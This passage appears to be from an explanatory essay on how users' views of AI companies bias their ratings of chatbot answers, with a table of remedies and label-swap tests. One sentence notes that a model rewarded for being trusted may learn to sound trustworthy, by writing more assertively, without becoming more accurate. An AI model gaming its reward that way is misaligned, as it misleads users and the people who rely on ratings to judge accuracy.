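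A complaint channel could lower a company's ratings as well as raise them. People in the same experiments also used unrelated scores to express praise, so a chatbot with devoted fans might lose some undeserved thumbs up. A longer form may also put people off responding, and mentioning the company could remind users of a grievance. The experiments involved restaurants and snack bars, not chatbots, so a developer should first show the second question to a random half of its users and compare the two groups' ratings.

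### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on why raters are responding to the source.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Weakest against | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the name | All three causes | Protesters who can identify the model | AI text under human and AI labels |
| Adjusting for expectations | Substitution and inference | Protest, since a protester may expect a good answer | A proposal that follows from the landing-page experiment |
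| Narrower questions | Substitution | Protest | LLM judges, and studies of rubrics without source labels |
| Supplying facts | Inference | Protest | Referendums and LLM judges |
| Asking raters to ignore the source | Substitution | Protest | Experiments on persuasion |
| A separate complaint channel | Protest | Inference | Consumer surveys |

Only the first row is based on people's ratings of AI text with and without source labels. Before relying on any of the other remedies, a developer should test it on a random half of the raters in a label-swap experiment. If the remedy works, the ratings gap between company names should shrink, while the gap between good and bad answers should stay the same or grow. If both gaps shrink, the remedy has only made the ratings less informative.

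### Reasons not to correct everything

People know whose chatbot they are using, and their opinion of the company affects what they get from the answer. Morabito and colleagues observe that the model and the message about it reach users together. If someone distrusts a chatbot so much that she ignores the correct dose it gives her, the answer hasn't helped her, even though raters who didn't know its source would approve of it. The developer might be able to help by linking to the official leaflet, but it would have no reason to if it had removed all signs of distrust from its data.

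A model rewarded for being trusted may learn to sound trustworthy, for example by writing more assertively, without becoming more accurate. Ratings from people who know the source are therefore useful for finding out whether users distrust a product, but accuracy checks and blind ratings are safer for deciding which answers to reward.

Protest ratings can also be legitimate feedback. Users who gave ChatGPT one star after the Pentagon deal were telling OpenAI what they thought of the deal, and a company that deleted such ratings as noise would lose that information. Routine quality checks could delete them by accident. LMArena removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual because it considers their choices arbitrary. A similar filter inside a product might remove a user who had marked down every answer in protest. The developer can keep such ratings out of training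 and still pass them to the people responsible for the decision being protested.

Developers also have an incentive to treat criticism as bias. If conservatives give a chatbot's political answers low ratings, the cause may be dislike of the company, a slant in the answers, or both. Adjusting for their attitude to the company could remove evidence of a slant along with the effect of the dislike, and nobody outside the company would know. Leaderboards offer a partial solution. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that its ranking code and some of its data are public, so outsiders can check the results, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. A developer could likewise publish its named and blind ratings side by side and explain any adjustments to either.
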